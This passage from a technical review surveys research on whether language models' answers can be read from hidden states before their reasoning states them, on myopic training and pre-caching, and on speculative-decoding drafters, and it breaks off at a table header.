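On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the text revealed the answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability from beginning to end. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually together. The researchers trained the probe only on MMLU, which could explain a weaker score on GPQA-Diamond, but forced answering showed the same pattern without a probe.

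They call the MMLU reasoning "performative" because the model goes on writing as if it were still working on the question. In one response, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. But some of the apparent deliberation was real. Phrases that mark a change of course, such as "wait", were about twice as common per step in responses where the probe was not confident throughout as in those where it was. On a question about the output of a line of Python code, the probe favoured the answer for Python 2 until the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and then the text and the probe switched together.

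Boppana and colleagues didn't edit any hidden states, so their evidence shows only that the answer was available early. If a model gives the same letter when forced to answer at the start as it does at the end, it could have given that answer without the reasoning. This doesn't show whether the reasoning influenced what the model wrote.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found a similar split in Gemma-3-4B, a small chat model, using the logit and Jacobian lenses. They counted the answer as present if a lens ranked it first at any layer and token before the first reasoning token. Searching so many places would produce some hits by chance, so they also searched for a plausible wrong answer.

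| Type of question | Correct answer ranked first | Wrong answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling one fact | 89–92% | at most 5% |
| Combining two facts | 39–43% | at most 5% |
| Several deductions in a row | 53–63% | at most 5% |
| Putting objects in order from clues | 5–7% | 16–20% |

This experiment included no edits, but an earlier one in the same work shows why edits matter. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the Jacobian lens shows "Texas" both at "Dallas" and at the final "is". Swapping Texas for another state at "Dallas" made the model name the new state's capital in 92% of cases. The same swap at "is" did so in at most 8%, so the word was just as readable there but had almost no effect on the answer.

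When a question does need reasoning, the answer tends to settle partway through. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models on four sets of maths, logic and science problems, leaving out questions that the model got right with no reasoning. The researchers cut each chain of thought after every sentence and forced an answer. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. The jump came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning tokens in Google's Gemma 4, but after 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. On competition maths with gpt-oss-20b, the answer depended much more on the text up to the jump than on the text after it. Altering a fifth of the numbers before the jump left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the same change was made after it.

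Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested gpt-oss-20b on decisions to move left, right, up or down in a small maze. Over the first tenth of the reasoning, the model assigned an average probability of .35 to the move it eventually made, not far above the .25 of a random guess. This rose to .92 over the last quarter. The figures were almost the same when the researchers counted only points before the model had named its choice in the text, so it was not just repeating what it had written. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the researchers transplanted the reasoning from one decision into another, the move the model was forced to choose tended to follow the transplanted text, whereas editing the hidden states gave little control over the move.

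An early lean read from a model's hidden states may also fail to match its final answer. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. In 194 of 210 runs the model said to walk, which would leave the car at home. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states, on the tokens just before the recommendation. The oracle gave "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in "walk", but also in 5 of 6 that ended in "drive". These samples are small, and the oracle was sensitive to how Jo phrased the question. In the five "drive" runs, either the reasoning overrode an early lean or the oracle picked up something other than a decision.

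### The candidate about to be named

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that any probe placed inside the reasoning may be detecting the next word when it seems to detect the final answer. A chain of thought that weighs several candidate answers has to name them, and just before it writes a name, the hidden state must contain what the network needs to produce that name.

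Han and colleagues tested this on DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which every candidate appears once in the same role, so surface features give no clue to the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 99% of them when it wrote out its reasoning as ordinary text with its thinking mode off. The researchers took the hidden states at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. On these hidden states they trained two small probes of the same kind, one to predict the candidate about to be named and one to predict the final answer.

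| Model | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | .966 (.234) | .221 (.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .867 (.244) | .240 (.192) |

The probe identified the next candidate almost every time, but it identified the final answer barely more often than chance. The two chance levels differ because the next candidate is always a wrong one, which leaves one fewer candidate to guess from.

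They also measured the probe's accuracy in reading the answer near the point where the conclusion first names it. Sixteen tokens before, accuracy was .182, which is chance. It rose to .393 four tokens before and .857 one token before, then fell to .389 two tokens after. The .857 mostly reflects the word the model was about to write, though on its own it could be mistaken for a decision.

A probe can also fail because it is too weak. Han and colleagues checked this by adding the correct candidate's own vector to the hidden states. At a tenth of full strength, this raised the probe's accuracy for Qwen from .221 to .317. The probe could therefore detect a fairly weak answer signal of that form, though the model might represent the answer in some other way. The result wasn't specific to the last layer. The next candidate was readable from layer 20 of 32 onwards, and the probe's accuracy on the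 final answer was near chance at every layer tested.

This objection applies to the nearly perfect tool-call scores at the end of the reasoning, immediately before the model acts. It doesn't apply to the tool-call probes just before the first reasoning token, or to the probes of Cox and colleagues at the colon after "Let's think step by step". In both cases the next token begins the reasoning, so an imminent mention of the answer cannot explain the scores. One also wouldn't expect an early answer on DecisionDepth, because Llama-3.1-8B answered at chance without written reasoning.

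### A counterexample and two failures

Han and colleagues then ran the comparison on Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on, using MMLU questions and an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. Over 467 questions, the probe at layer 22 beat its baseline by .628 for the final answer and by .230 for the next option letter the model would mention, reversing the earlier order.

Two further checks suggest that this probe was reading the model's own answer. It beat the baseline by .402 even before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it wasn't solving the questions itself. Both results support the finding that models' answers to exam questions can be read early.

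An earlier attempt to reproduce that finding failed. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, a probe a quarter of the way into the reasoning scored .294, against .267 for always guessing the most common letter. It reached .915 only at the end. But this probe received only the last 64 tokens, while Boppana and colleagues gave theirs all the tokens so far, so the failure is weak evidence about the larger models.

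The interventions were no more conclusive. Han and colleagues first steered hidden states in the direction their answer probe used. As a check, they steered at the point where the model gives its answer, where changing it should have been easiest. None of the 400 answers changed, so they rightly drew no conclusion from the method. They then replaced the whole hidden state just before the model named one candidate with the state from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random place in the same text. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any edit.

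The first half of that result is almost guaranteed, because the edit comes right before the word it changes. The second half is more interesting because it suggests that naming a candidate and choosing it are separate in this task, as when a person lists a suspect in order to rule them out. The researchers treat this second finding as exploratory, because they hadn't decided beforehand how large a change in the answer would count.

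### Task, model, probe and position

The two sets of results from Han and colleagues differ in task, model, probe type, position and thinking mode. The team tried to separate these factors by running two models on both tasks under one protocol. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next candidate failed to train properly with either model, so half the comparison is missing. Other studies provide some of the missing evidence.

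Task difficulty is the best-supported explanation for why some answers are readable early and others are not, because the difference appears within a single model. DeepSeek-R1's answers are readable early on MMLU but not on GPQA-Diamond, and Gemma-3-4B's are readable early for recalled facts but not for ordering puzzles. "Difficulty" here seems to mean whether the model can reach the answer in one pass from what it has memorised. A puzzle with invented names may be easy for a person but still require the model to write out steps.

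The model matters too. Among versions of DeepSeek-R1, the answer tended to be readable earlier in larger models, though the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions were much alike. The failed steering of GPT-OSS 20B suggests that reasoning training may matter more. Yet Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-4B gave almost identical results on the 415 MMLU questions they shared, at the earlier of the two layers tested. Qwen3.5-4B is also the model whose probes favoured the next candidate on DecisionDepth, so the choice of model alone can't explain the reversal.

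The type of probe alone can determine the result. On the same DeepSeek-R1 responses, the attention probe reached 88% accuracy, while a linear probe on one token at a time reached 32%, barely above guessing. The answer apparently isn't encoded at every token, so a probe has to find the tokens that hold it. The attention probe scored only 28% when trained on random labels, which means it wasn't memorising. But because it takes in the question and all the reasoning so far, it could combine clues that the model had not yet combined.

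The rival explanation for a probe's result depends on the probe's position. At the end of the prompt, the probe may be reading a property of the question. In the middle of the reasoning, it may be reading the next name, and just before the conclusion, it may be reading the answer as the model begins to write it.

### What a decisive test would need

A better test would use one reasoning model, with its thinking mode on, on questions it can answer without reasoning and questions it can't. Resampling each question many times would show how far the prompt determines the answer. At each position, the same probe would have to predict both the final answer and the next candidate answer, with a text-only classifier for comparison. The test should also include questions the model gets wrong, because otherwise a probe that detects the correct answer can't be distinguished from one that detects the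 model's answer.

The intervention would have to change only the hidden states of the prompt and leave every later token alone. Suppose that such an edit changes the reasoning and moves the final answer from B to C. Two further runs would show how:

1. Put the new reasoning after the original, unedited prompt. If the model now answers C, the written text is enough to carry the change.
2. Put the original reasoning after the edited prompt. If the model still answers C, the prompt's states reached the answer through the cache, even though the text argued for B.

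A change in the second run would be evidence for the strong form of the claim. If only the first run changed, the early state would have influenced the answer by shaping the reasoning, as an early hunch reasonably might. If neither run gave C, the answer would depend on the early state and the reasoning together.

A null result would count as evidence only if the same edit reliably changed the answer in a case where it should, such as a question the model answers without reasoning. Han and colleagues lacked that check for their steering. They also recommend deciding in advance the smallest change in the final answer that would matter, so that a result such as 0.5% against 0.3% is clear to interpret.

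## Training experiments on preparing for later tokens

Editing a trained model can show that it uses an early state, but not why training produced that state. The standard training objective scores a model only on its predictions of the next token, so a feature computed at "moth" that helps to predict "bat" several tokens later seems not to improve the score at "moth".

### How a later loss reaches an earlier state

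Training scores the network's prediction at every position of a real text. The loss at position $j$, written $\ell_j$, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Training then computes the gradient, the rate at which the total loss changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

In the text "The moth flew into the night, and a bat followed", the model predicts "bat" at the position of "a". If it gives "bat" a low probability, the loss at that position is high. Attention there uses keys and values computed at "moth", so the loss also depends on that earlier computation, and its gradient includes a term for changing it.

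The network uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position. To keep the terms apart, write $\theta_i$ for the copy of the weights at work at position $i$. The gradient of the total loss $\ell$ is then

$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i}_{\text{own next token}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j=i+1}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j}_{\text{off-diagonal: later tokens}}\Big)$$

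For a text with three predictions, the terms form a grid:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at position 1 | own | **later** | **later** |
| Weights at position 2 | 0 | own | **later** |
| Weights at position 3 | 0 | 0 | own |

The zeros are there because no position can affect an earlier one. The bold off-diagonal terms train a column to produce states that later columns can use.

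That reward depends on how hard the later prediction is given the true text before it, which the network sees during training. When it predicts "bat", it already has "night, and a", so preparation helps only if "bat" is still hard to predict from those tokens. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes a task where the later predictions are too easy to reward preparation. The prompt lists the links of a graph with several branches leaving one root, and the model must write the path from the root to the end of one branch. Each later node is easy to find from the node before it. Only the first step requires tracing the branch back from its end, and the later losses don't help with that step because the true first node is already in the text. Models trained on next tokens learned to pick a first node at random and follow the branch from there. Yet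 they did very well, in some cases perfectly, on unseen paths when the graph was always the same and they could store it in their weights.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, note that maximising next-token likelihood is the same as maximising the likelihood of whole documents if computational limits are ignored. They also prove that recurrent networks trained only on next-token loss can produce text that no checker of limited size can distinguish from the training text by looking at $k$ tokens at a time. The required network size grows with $k$ but not with document length.

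Computation does matter in some cases. A program can easily write true sentences of the form "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ..." by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A language model has to write the product first and then factor it, which becomes infeasible for large enough numbers.

### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and the myopia gap

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for why hidden states help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes features for later use, even if they are irrelevant to the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, it computes only features that help with the next token, and those same features happen to help later.

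Wu and colleagues separate them with myopic training, which removes the off-diagonal terms from the gradient. Later columns still attend to earlier ones, but training treats the earlier hidden states as constants, so no column is trained to help a later one. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best normal model.

Suppose a column produces one number, $h$. Its own prediction has a loss of $(h-1)^2$, and a later prediction that reads $h$ has a loss of $(h-3)^2$. Normal training minimises the sum and gives $h=2$, for a total loss of 1 + 1 = 2. Myopic training minimises only the first loss and gives $h=1$, for a total of 0 + 4 = 4. The myopia gap is 4 − 2 = 2. If both predictions worked best at $h=1$, both methods would give $h=1$ and the gap would be zero, which is the breadcrumbs case.

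Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training converges to a myopic solution under certain conditions, including a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum. Transformers don't meet that condition, so the proof is suggestive for them but doesn't guarantee the same result.

### Sines, multiplication and GPT-2

The first test used a task that rewards preparing for later tokens. At each position the network receives a random number $x$ and a coin flip that comes up heads with probability $p$. It must output $x$ on tails and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten positions on heads. A two-layer transformer can compute each sine in layer 1, when $x$ arrives, and add up ten of them in layer 2. Without that preparation, layer 2 has to compute a complicated function of ten numbers at once.

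The table shows the loss divided by $p$ for two-layer models. Always answering zero scores 1.26.

| $p$ | Chance that a given sine is never needed | Normal training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Linear probes found the sine of the current number after layer 1 of the normally trained models. A linear probe can't compute the sine itself, because $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have almost no linear relationship. The network computed the sine even at $p=0.01$, where a given sine usually goes unused. The layer has spare capacity for this, since the output on tails is a copy of the input. A model that has to predict English at every position has less spare capacity, so the task shows that gradient descent can produce pre-caching, but not how often it does so in language models.

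In a less artificial example, Wu and colleagues trained networks the size of GPT-2-small to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. On products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number, the normally trained model reached 99% accuracy and the myopic model 26%. They then padded inputs of at most five digits with zeros to a length of ten. The extra tokens helped the normal model, probably because it computed parts of the answer in the columns above the zeros. Myopic training does not reinforce such early computation, and the myopic model's accuracy on five-digit products fell from 39% to 5%.

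For ordinary text, they trained GPT-2-small from scratch on 4.6 million sequences from MS MARCO, a dataset built from web search. They cut each sequence to 64 tokens. Cross-entropy is the average loss per token.

| Model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading past states from the frozen normal model | 3.26 |
| No access to past states | 5.33 |

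The myopia gap is 0.12, so the normal model gives the correct token about 13% more probability on average. The myopic model still gets 94% of the improvement from past states (1.93 of 2.05). On text from old books, the myopic model predicted better than the normal model at the beginning of a sequence and then fell behind, as one would expect if normal training slightly lowers accuracy early in a sequence to improve it later.

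A small gap could be the net result of two large effects. If the normal model's present predictions were 1.00 worse and its later ones 1.12 better, the gap would also be 0.12. The third row of the table reports a test of this possibility. Wu and colleagues trained a model that reads the normal model's past states but optimises only its own next-token predictions. It did just 0.02 better than the normal model, so preparing for later tokens was making the normal model's present predictions only slightly worse. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what GPT-2-small does.

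They also trained eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. The dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch, so all eight started from published checkpoints that had been trained normally. Those checkpoints could already pre-cache, and the additional myopic training may have been too short to remove all of it, so the measured gaps may be too small. The trend with size is better evidence than any single value.

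Gradient sizes roughly indicate how strong the two signals are. During normal training of Pythia-410M, the diagonal part of the gradient was consistently larger than the off-diagonal part.

### A third source of features

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third mechanism, which they call circuit sharing, to pre-caching and breadcrumbs. The network uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at position 50 will also appear at position 5, where it may not help. To remove circuit sharing, they give the early and late positions separate weights.

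One of their toy tasks begins with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. The model must then repeatedly output the token that most often followed "A" among those ten. A two-layer network can mark each token that comes right after an "A" in its first layer and look up the marked tokens in its second. During the random tokens, the mark doesn't help predict the next token. Myopic models never learned the task, with or without shared weights.

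The researchers also traced where features come from in a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They trained the model once, fitted probes for the state of each square, and then repeated the same training run while measuring how far each part of the gradient pushed the model towards those features. For squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, the direct signal from the next token had no clear effect. Circuit sharing contributed most, and pre-caching made a smaller positive contribution. Probes could therefore recover these squares, though less accurately than the ones that matter for the next move. Information that the next token doesn't need may therefore come from circuit sharing rather than preparation for later tokens.

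Rofin and colleagues then trained four-layer language models on simple children's stories. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29 and the normal ones 2.53, a gap of 0.76, which is six times the gap in GPT-2-small. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles did about equally well in both, so these models didn't need pre-caching for simple grammar. They did seem to need it to represent a token's position in the story.

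The larger gap may partly reflect a stricter form of myopic training. In Wu and colleagues' version, a later position can still train the matrices that turn earlier hidden states into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after the keys and values are computed, so later positions can't train the network to make its earlier states easy to find. Training was also short, at 1,000 steps, so a model that simply learned more slowly would show a gap too.

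### Delayed effects and look-ahead in Gemma 2

Retraining a large model twice is too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues estimated the balance from the finished network. They used a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a transcoder but breaks a hidden state into features instead of imitating the feed-forward steps. For each feature in layer 15, they found a token where it was strongly active, switched it off there, and measured how far the predictions at the next token and the ones after it shifted, in KL divergence:

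$$Q=\frac{\text{total shift in predictions after the next token}}{\text{shift in the next-token prediction}}$$

If switching off a feature shifts the next-token prediction by 0.1 and the later predictions by 0.5 in total, then $Q$ is 5. A high value suggests the feature arose mainly through pre-caching, although the argument is approximate and holds only near the final weights.

Among the 14,565 features with a measurable effect, those related to code, mathematics or text structure were more likely to have very high or very low values of $Q$. Steering towards high-$Q$ features made the model write more code and punctuation. This makes sense because a program has structure, such as open brackets, that the model must track long before it matters.

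Rofin and colleagues next trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from the same layer, much as the linear method in *Future Lens* does. At every distance, the map's reliance on a feature correlated negatively with the feature's $Q$, so the map drew more on features that mainly affect the next token. If pre-caching explained why hidden states predict later text, the correlation should have been positive. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

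That seems right for look-ahead in ordinary text, but the result is weaker evidence about planning in particular cases. The map was trained on a broad mix of text and could use only information that a single matrix can extract, so it would mostly pick up topic, style and common phrases. A feature that prepares a rhyme in one poem in a thousand would hardly affect the map.

The result also shows that a good probe score and a large myopia gap measure different things, and neither implies the other. In the sine task, the network computes a value needed for a later answer, but its early states don't predict that answer because the answer also depends on later random coin flips. In the breadcrumbs case, a state can predict later text very well even though the network computed nothing specifically for that text.

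### Separate streams for memory and prediction

If one hidden state has to help predict both the next token and later ones, using separate vectors for the two might help. *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling* (2017) tried an early version of this idea in a recurrent network with attention, using separate vectors for keys, values and next-word prediction. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tried it in transformers with 53 million to 1.678 billion parameters.

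An extra learned token follows every token of the text. The column above each text token stores keys and values that all later columns can read. The column above each extra token predicts the next text token, and the network discards that column's keys and values after 64 tokens. Both columns use the same weights.

The extra column also gives the model more computation before each prediction, which could improve the results even without separating the two jobs. The researchers therefore trained a control that has the extra column but uses it for both jobs. Each model trained on 20 billion tokens of educational web text.

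| Parameters | Standard | Extra column, jobs together | Jobs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 1.678 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

The numbers are losses on unseen text from the same source. At the largest size, separation improved the loss by 0.068 and the control improved it by 0.048. The improvement due to separation alone is about 0.02 at every size, which happens to match the sacrifice that Wu and colleagues measured in GPT-2-small. The advantage was larger on four other text collections, where the largest separated model improved the loss by 0.149 and the control by 0.055. The separated model's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 63.2% to 66.3%, while the control reached 64.8%. A version that kept the extra column's keys and values permanently, and so had much more memory, also did worse than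 the separated model.

The researchers measured how much of the gradient at each column came from losses up to 512 tokens later. As they had predicted, the columns that store memory received relatively more gradient from these later losses than a standard transformer's columns do, and the prediction columns received less. When the models could read only the last 64 tokens of their stored memory, the separated model's loss rose 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as the control's, because the separated model relied more on what its earlier columns had stored.

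The experiment is evidence that the two jobs compete at least a little in a standard transformer. Similarly, *LightMTP* (2026) reports that in multi-token training, making later tokens more decodable from the last layer eventually worsens next-token prediction. These results don't show what the stored states contain, which could be grammar, topic or bookkeeping as easily as a planned word.

Separation nearly doubles the computation needed for training but adds little when the model generates text. In *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026) reduced this extra computation with a prediction stream that writes no keys or values. Like the top layer of a standard transformer, this stream can affect later text only through the chosen token. On a model with 1 billion parameters, the loss was 0.028 lower than with standard training after the same number of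 training tokens. With the same machine time, the advantage shrank to between 0.005 and 0.013. With the same number of arithmetic operations, the loss was 0.006 higher than with standard training when the separate stream was used throughout, but 0.005 to 0.009 lower when it was switched on partway through.

Looped transformers run the same layers several times before each prediction. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (Monea, Ramji and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which only the first run stores a full cache, and the later runs read it to refine the prediction. With five runs and 1 billion parameters, this model had a perplexity ($e$ raised to the loss) of 10.32, compared with 11.39 for a looped model that stores a cache on every run, and its cache was almost five times smaller. When the researchers blocked the gradient from the later runs back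 through the shared cache, much as myopic training blocks it between positions, the model could still read the cache but lost its advantage in quality and stability.

### Short and long horizons

Myopia experiments measure the benefit of preparation but not how far ahead it reaches. *Internal Planning in Language Models*, whose web-text results came up earlier, also estimated that distance on two artificial tasks. It again measured how much information the prompt's codes share with those behind each generated token by counting how often pairs of codes occur together. Here a single code covered the whole prompt at every layer except the last.

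The first task used sentences from an artificial grammar with local rules. The shared information was highest for the first generated token and fell to about a fifth of that by the tenth. In the second task, path finding, the prompt lists the links of a random graph and the model has to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. For example, if the links include 1–11, 11–8 and 8–2, a valid path from 1 to 2 is 1, 11, 8, 2. With paths of four nodes, the prompt's code shared more information with the state that produced the second middle node than with the state that produced the first. With paths of six nodes, the shared information stayed fairly high along the whole path. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

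The researchers suggest that the model may be working backwards from the goal, as a person might. A simpler possibility is that it records the goal's neighbours without having found a path, since the last middle node must be one of them and the prompt states the goal's links directly. Part of the drop in the grammar task could also come from random sampling, if the models used it, because an open-ended grammar leaves more room for chance than a graph with two correct paths.

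Every graph had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. For short paths, when the model wrote one correct path, the prompt's code held 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. For long paths, it held 1.45 times as much. The model solved 92% of the short problems and 60% of the long ones. *Before the Choice* (2026) cautions that such a signal may arise because the state encodes how the graph is connected, because the model has worked out where each path leads, or because the decoder that reads the state has learned to reconstruct the answer.

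The method avoids training a probe on labels, but its compression affects the result because the number of available codes limits how much information the method can detect. The researchers therefore compare values only within one experiment and don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. They also didn't change any hidden states, so the experiments don't show whether the later columns used the information.

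### From small models to large ones

The artificial tasks show that next-token training can produce preparation for later tokens when a task requires it, but not how often ordinary text requires it. Looking ahead helps in the sine and path-finding tasks by design, while most words in a news article follow from recent context and general knowledge.

Three results suggest that preparation for later tokens increases with model size. The Pythia myopia gap grows with the number of parameters, the benefit of separating memory from prediction grows from 0.042 in the smallest model to 0.068 in the largest, and Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger Qwen-3 models. But the tiny story model had a bigger myopia gap than GPT-2-small, so the gap also depends on the data, the training time and how the gradient is cut. We can only guess whether any of these trends continue in models hundreds of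 times larger. Today's chat models are also trained with rewards for whole answers, which could encourage preparation in ways that none of these experiments tested.

The myopia gap is an average over all tokens, so a small gap is compatible with planning on particular tasks. Suppose one token in a thousand comes from rhyming verse, one verse token in ten is a rhyme word, and preparing the rhyme lowers the loss by 2 at each rhyme word, making the right word about seven times as likely. The average loss would fall by 2 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0002. GPT-2-small's whole gap is 600 times larger, so this effect would go unnoticed in a comparison of averages. The same applies to choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming, since most sentences don't involve such a choice.

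A large gap would not prove this kind of planning either, because pre-caching includes computations that don't involve choosing a later word, such as marking the tokens that follow an "A" or computing a sine.

Comparing normal and myopic models only on rhyme words would be a more sensitive test, but it would take a lot of compute because it requires training two models large enough to plan rhymes. Gemma-3-27B, the only model that used the line break in Ma and Rui's patching experiments, is about ten times the size of the largest model that Wu and colleagues trained myopically.

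## Evidence from systems that draft several tokens at once

Software that serves large language models often guesses several tokens ahead to save time. Some of these systems guess from the model's own hidden states, so their share of correct guesses is a practical measure of how much information those states contain about the next few tokens.

### Speculative decoding

Much of the time in a forward pass goes to moving the model's weights out of memory, which takes as long for one token as for ten. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) uses this to speed up generation. A fast drafter proposes several tokens, and the full model then runs once on all of them. That pass produces a next-token prediction at every position, as in training, so it can check the whole draft.

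The software goes through the draft from left to right. If the full model gives a drafted token probability $p$ and the drafter gave it $q$, the software keeps it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{p}{q}\right)$$

At the first rejection, it replaces the token and discards the rest of the draft.

Suppose the next token can only be "night" or "light". The drafter gives "night" a probability of .8, and the full model gives it .5. The drafter proposes "night" 80% of the time, and the software keeps that proposal with probability .5/.8 = .625, so it keeps "night" in .8 × .625 = 50% of cases. The drafter proposes "light" the other 20% of the time, and the software always keeps it. In the remaining 30% of cases, the software rejects "night" and must choose a replacement.

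The software draws that replacement in proportion to $\max(0,\,p-q)$, which is 0 for "night" and .3 for "light". The 30% of cases that need a replacement therefore all go to "light", and both words come out at 50%, as the full model requires. If the replacement were drawn from the full model's probabilities instead, "night" would be picked in half of those cases and end up at 65%. In general, a word appears as an accepted draft with probability $\min(p,q)$ and as a replacement with probability $\max(0,p-q)$, and these add up to $p$. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) contains the same proof. A bad drafter therefore slows generation down but never changes the distribution of the text. Under greedy decoding, the rule reduces to keeping a drafted token only if it is the full model's top choice.

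The chance that a drafted token is accepted is the sum of $\min(p,q)$ over the vocabulary, here .5 + .2 = .7. It reaches 1 only if the drafter's probabilities equal the full model's. The acceptance rate therefore measures how well a drafter can reproduce the model's predictions from its input, which may be the text, a hidden state or both.

### Heads that read only the hidden state

Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Medusa*, attach extra output heads to the last layer's hidden state $h$, an idea they take from work on blockwise decoding by Stern and colleagues in 2018. The model's own unembedding predicts the next token, and head $k$ predicts the token $k$ places after that:

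$$p^{(k)}=\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_2^{(k)}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1^{(k)}h)+h\right)\right)$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, and SiLU is a fixed nonlinear function. One version of Medusa keeps the model frozen and trains only the heads, so each head is a probe for a later token. The heads run before the software picks the next token, so they test what the state already contains at that point. A second version trains the model together with its heads. Its success is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the training pushes the model to make later tokens easy to read from the state.

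*Accelerating OpenPangu Inference on NPU via Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that on openPangu, a model from Huawei, the first such head's top choice was right 74.6% of the time and the second's 54.1%. For the token after the next, the linear method in *Future Lens* reached 29% on GPT-J. But GPT-J was processing ordinary text, while openPangu's heads were trained on the model's own output, which is probably much easier to predict. Including the model's control tokens in the training data, such as the markers around its hidden reasoning, also helped. Without them, the first head reached only 67.8%.

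Heads of this kind can also miss information that the hidden state contains. *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (Anand, Parwani and Cao, 2026) gives the example of a model that picks 0 or 1 at random and then keeps repeating it. The hidden state could represent this rule perfectly before the first bit appears, but separate heads can only give each position a 50% chance of being 0. A drafter that could see the first bit would copy it. With separate heads, the full model always accepts the first drafted bit, and accepts each later one half the time if it accepted those before it. Counting the token that the full model adds itself, each pass yields an average of 1 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … tokens, which stays below three however long the draft is.

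### Drafters that also read the emitted token

*EAGLE* (2024) pairs each hidden state with the token that followed it. A small transformer block uses these pairs to predict the next top-layer state, and the model's own unembedding turns that state into a token. The predicted state and token then feed into the next step of the draft. Drafts can branch into several candidate continuations, and *EAGLE-2* (2024) uses the drafter's confidence to determine where they branch. Hydra, which *EntMTP* (2026) describes, is closer to Medusa, but each of its heads also receives the tokens that earlier heads drafted.

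DeepSeek-V3 and many later models include a similar drafter, called a multi-token prediction (MTP) module. Galron, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Tail-Augmented Speculative Drafting with Hidden State Mixing and Gradient Detach*, explain that researchers first used multi-token prediction as an extra training objective to improve the model itself. In DeepSeek-V3's design, a module combines the hidden state at one position with the embedding of the next token and predicts the token after that. Each further module predicts one token further ahead. Training on these predictions also updates the main network.

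The success of these drafters cannot show what a state contained before the next token appeared. Once "New" is in the text, a drafter can propose "York" from that word alone. The drafters also attend to the top-layer states of all the earlier text, so their success doesn't show what a single state contains.

Training can make later tokens easier to read from the hidden states. Galron's team continued training Nemotron 3 Nano, an NVIDIA model, on 100 billion tokens in two ways. With the main network frozen, the first three drafted tokens had acceptance rates of 75%, 61% and 43%. When the main network was trained together with its drafter, the rates were 84%, 75% and 57%. The frozen network's hidden states were evidently not as useful as they could have been for predicting later text, although the adapted network may also have learned to write more predictable text.

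Access to the emitted token should help a drafter, but clean comparisons are hard to find. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports an average acceptance rate of 57% for Medusa heads and 54% for an MTP module on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The two methods differed in the full models' predictions as well as the drafters', so the gap can't be attributed to any one input.

### Acceptance by distance and kind of text

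Galron and colleagues measured acceptance with greedy decoding on prompts from 18 public datasets. Position 1 is the token right after the one the full model has just emitted.

| Model and drafter | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
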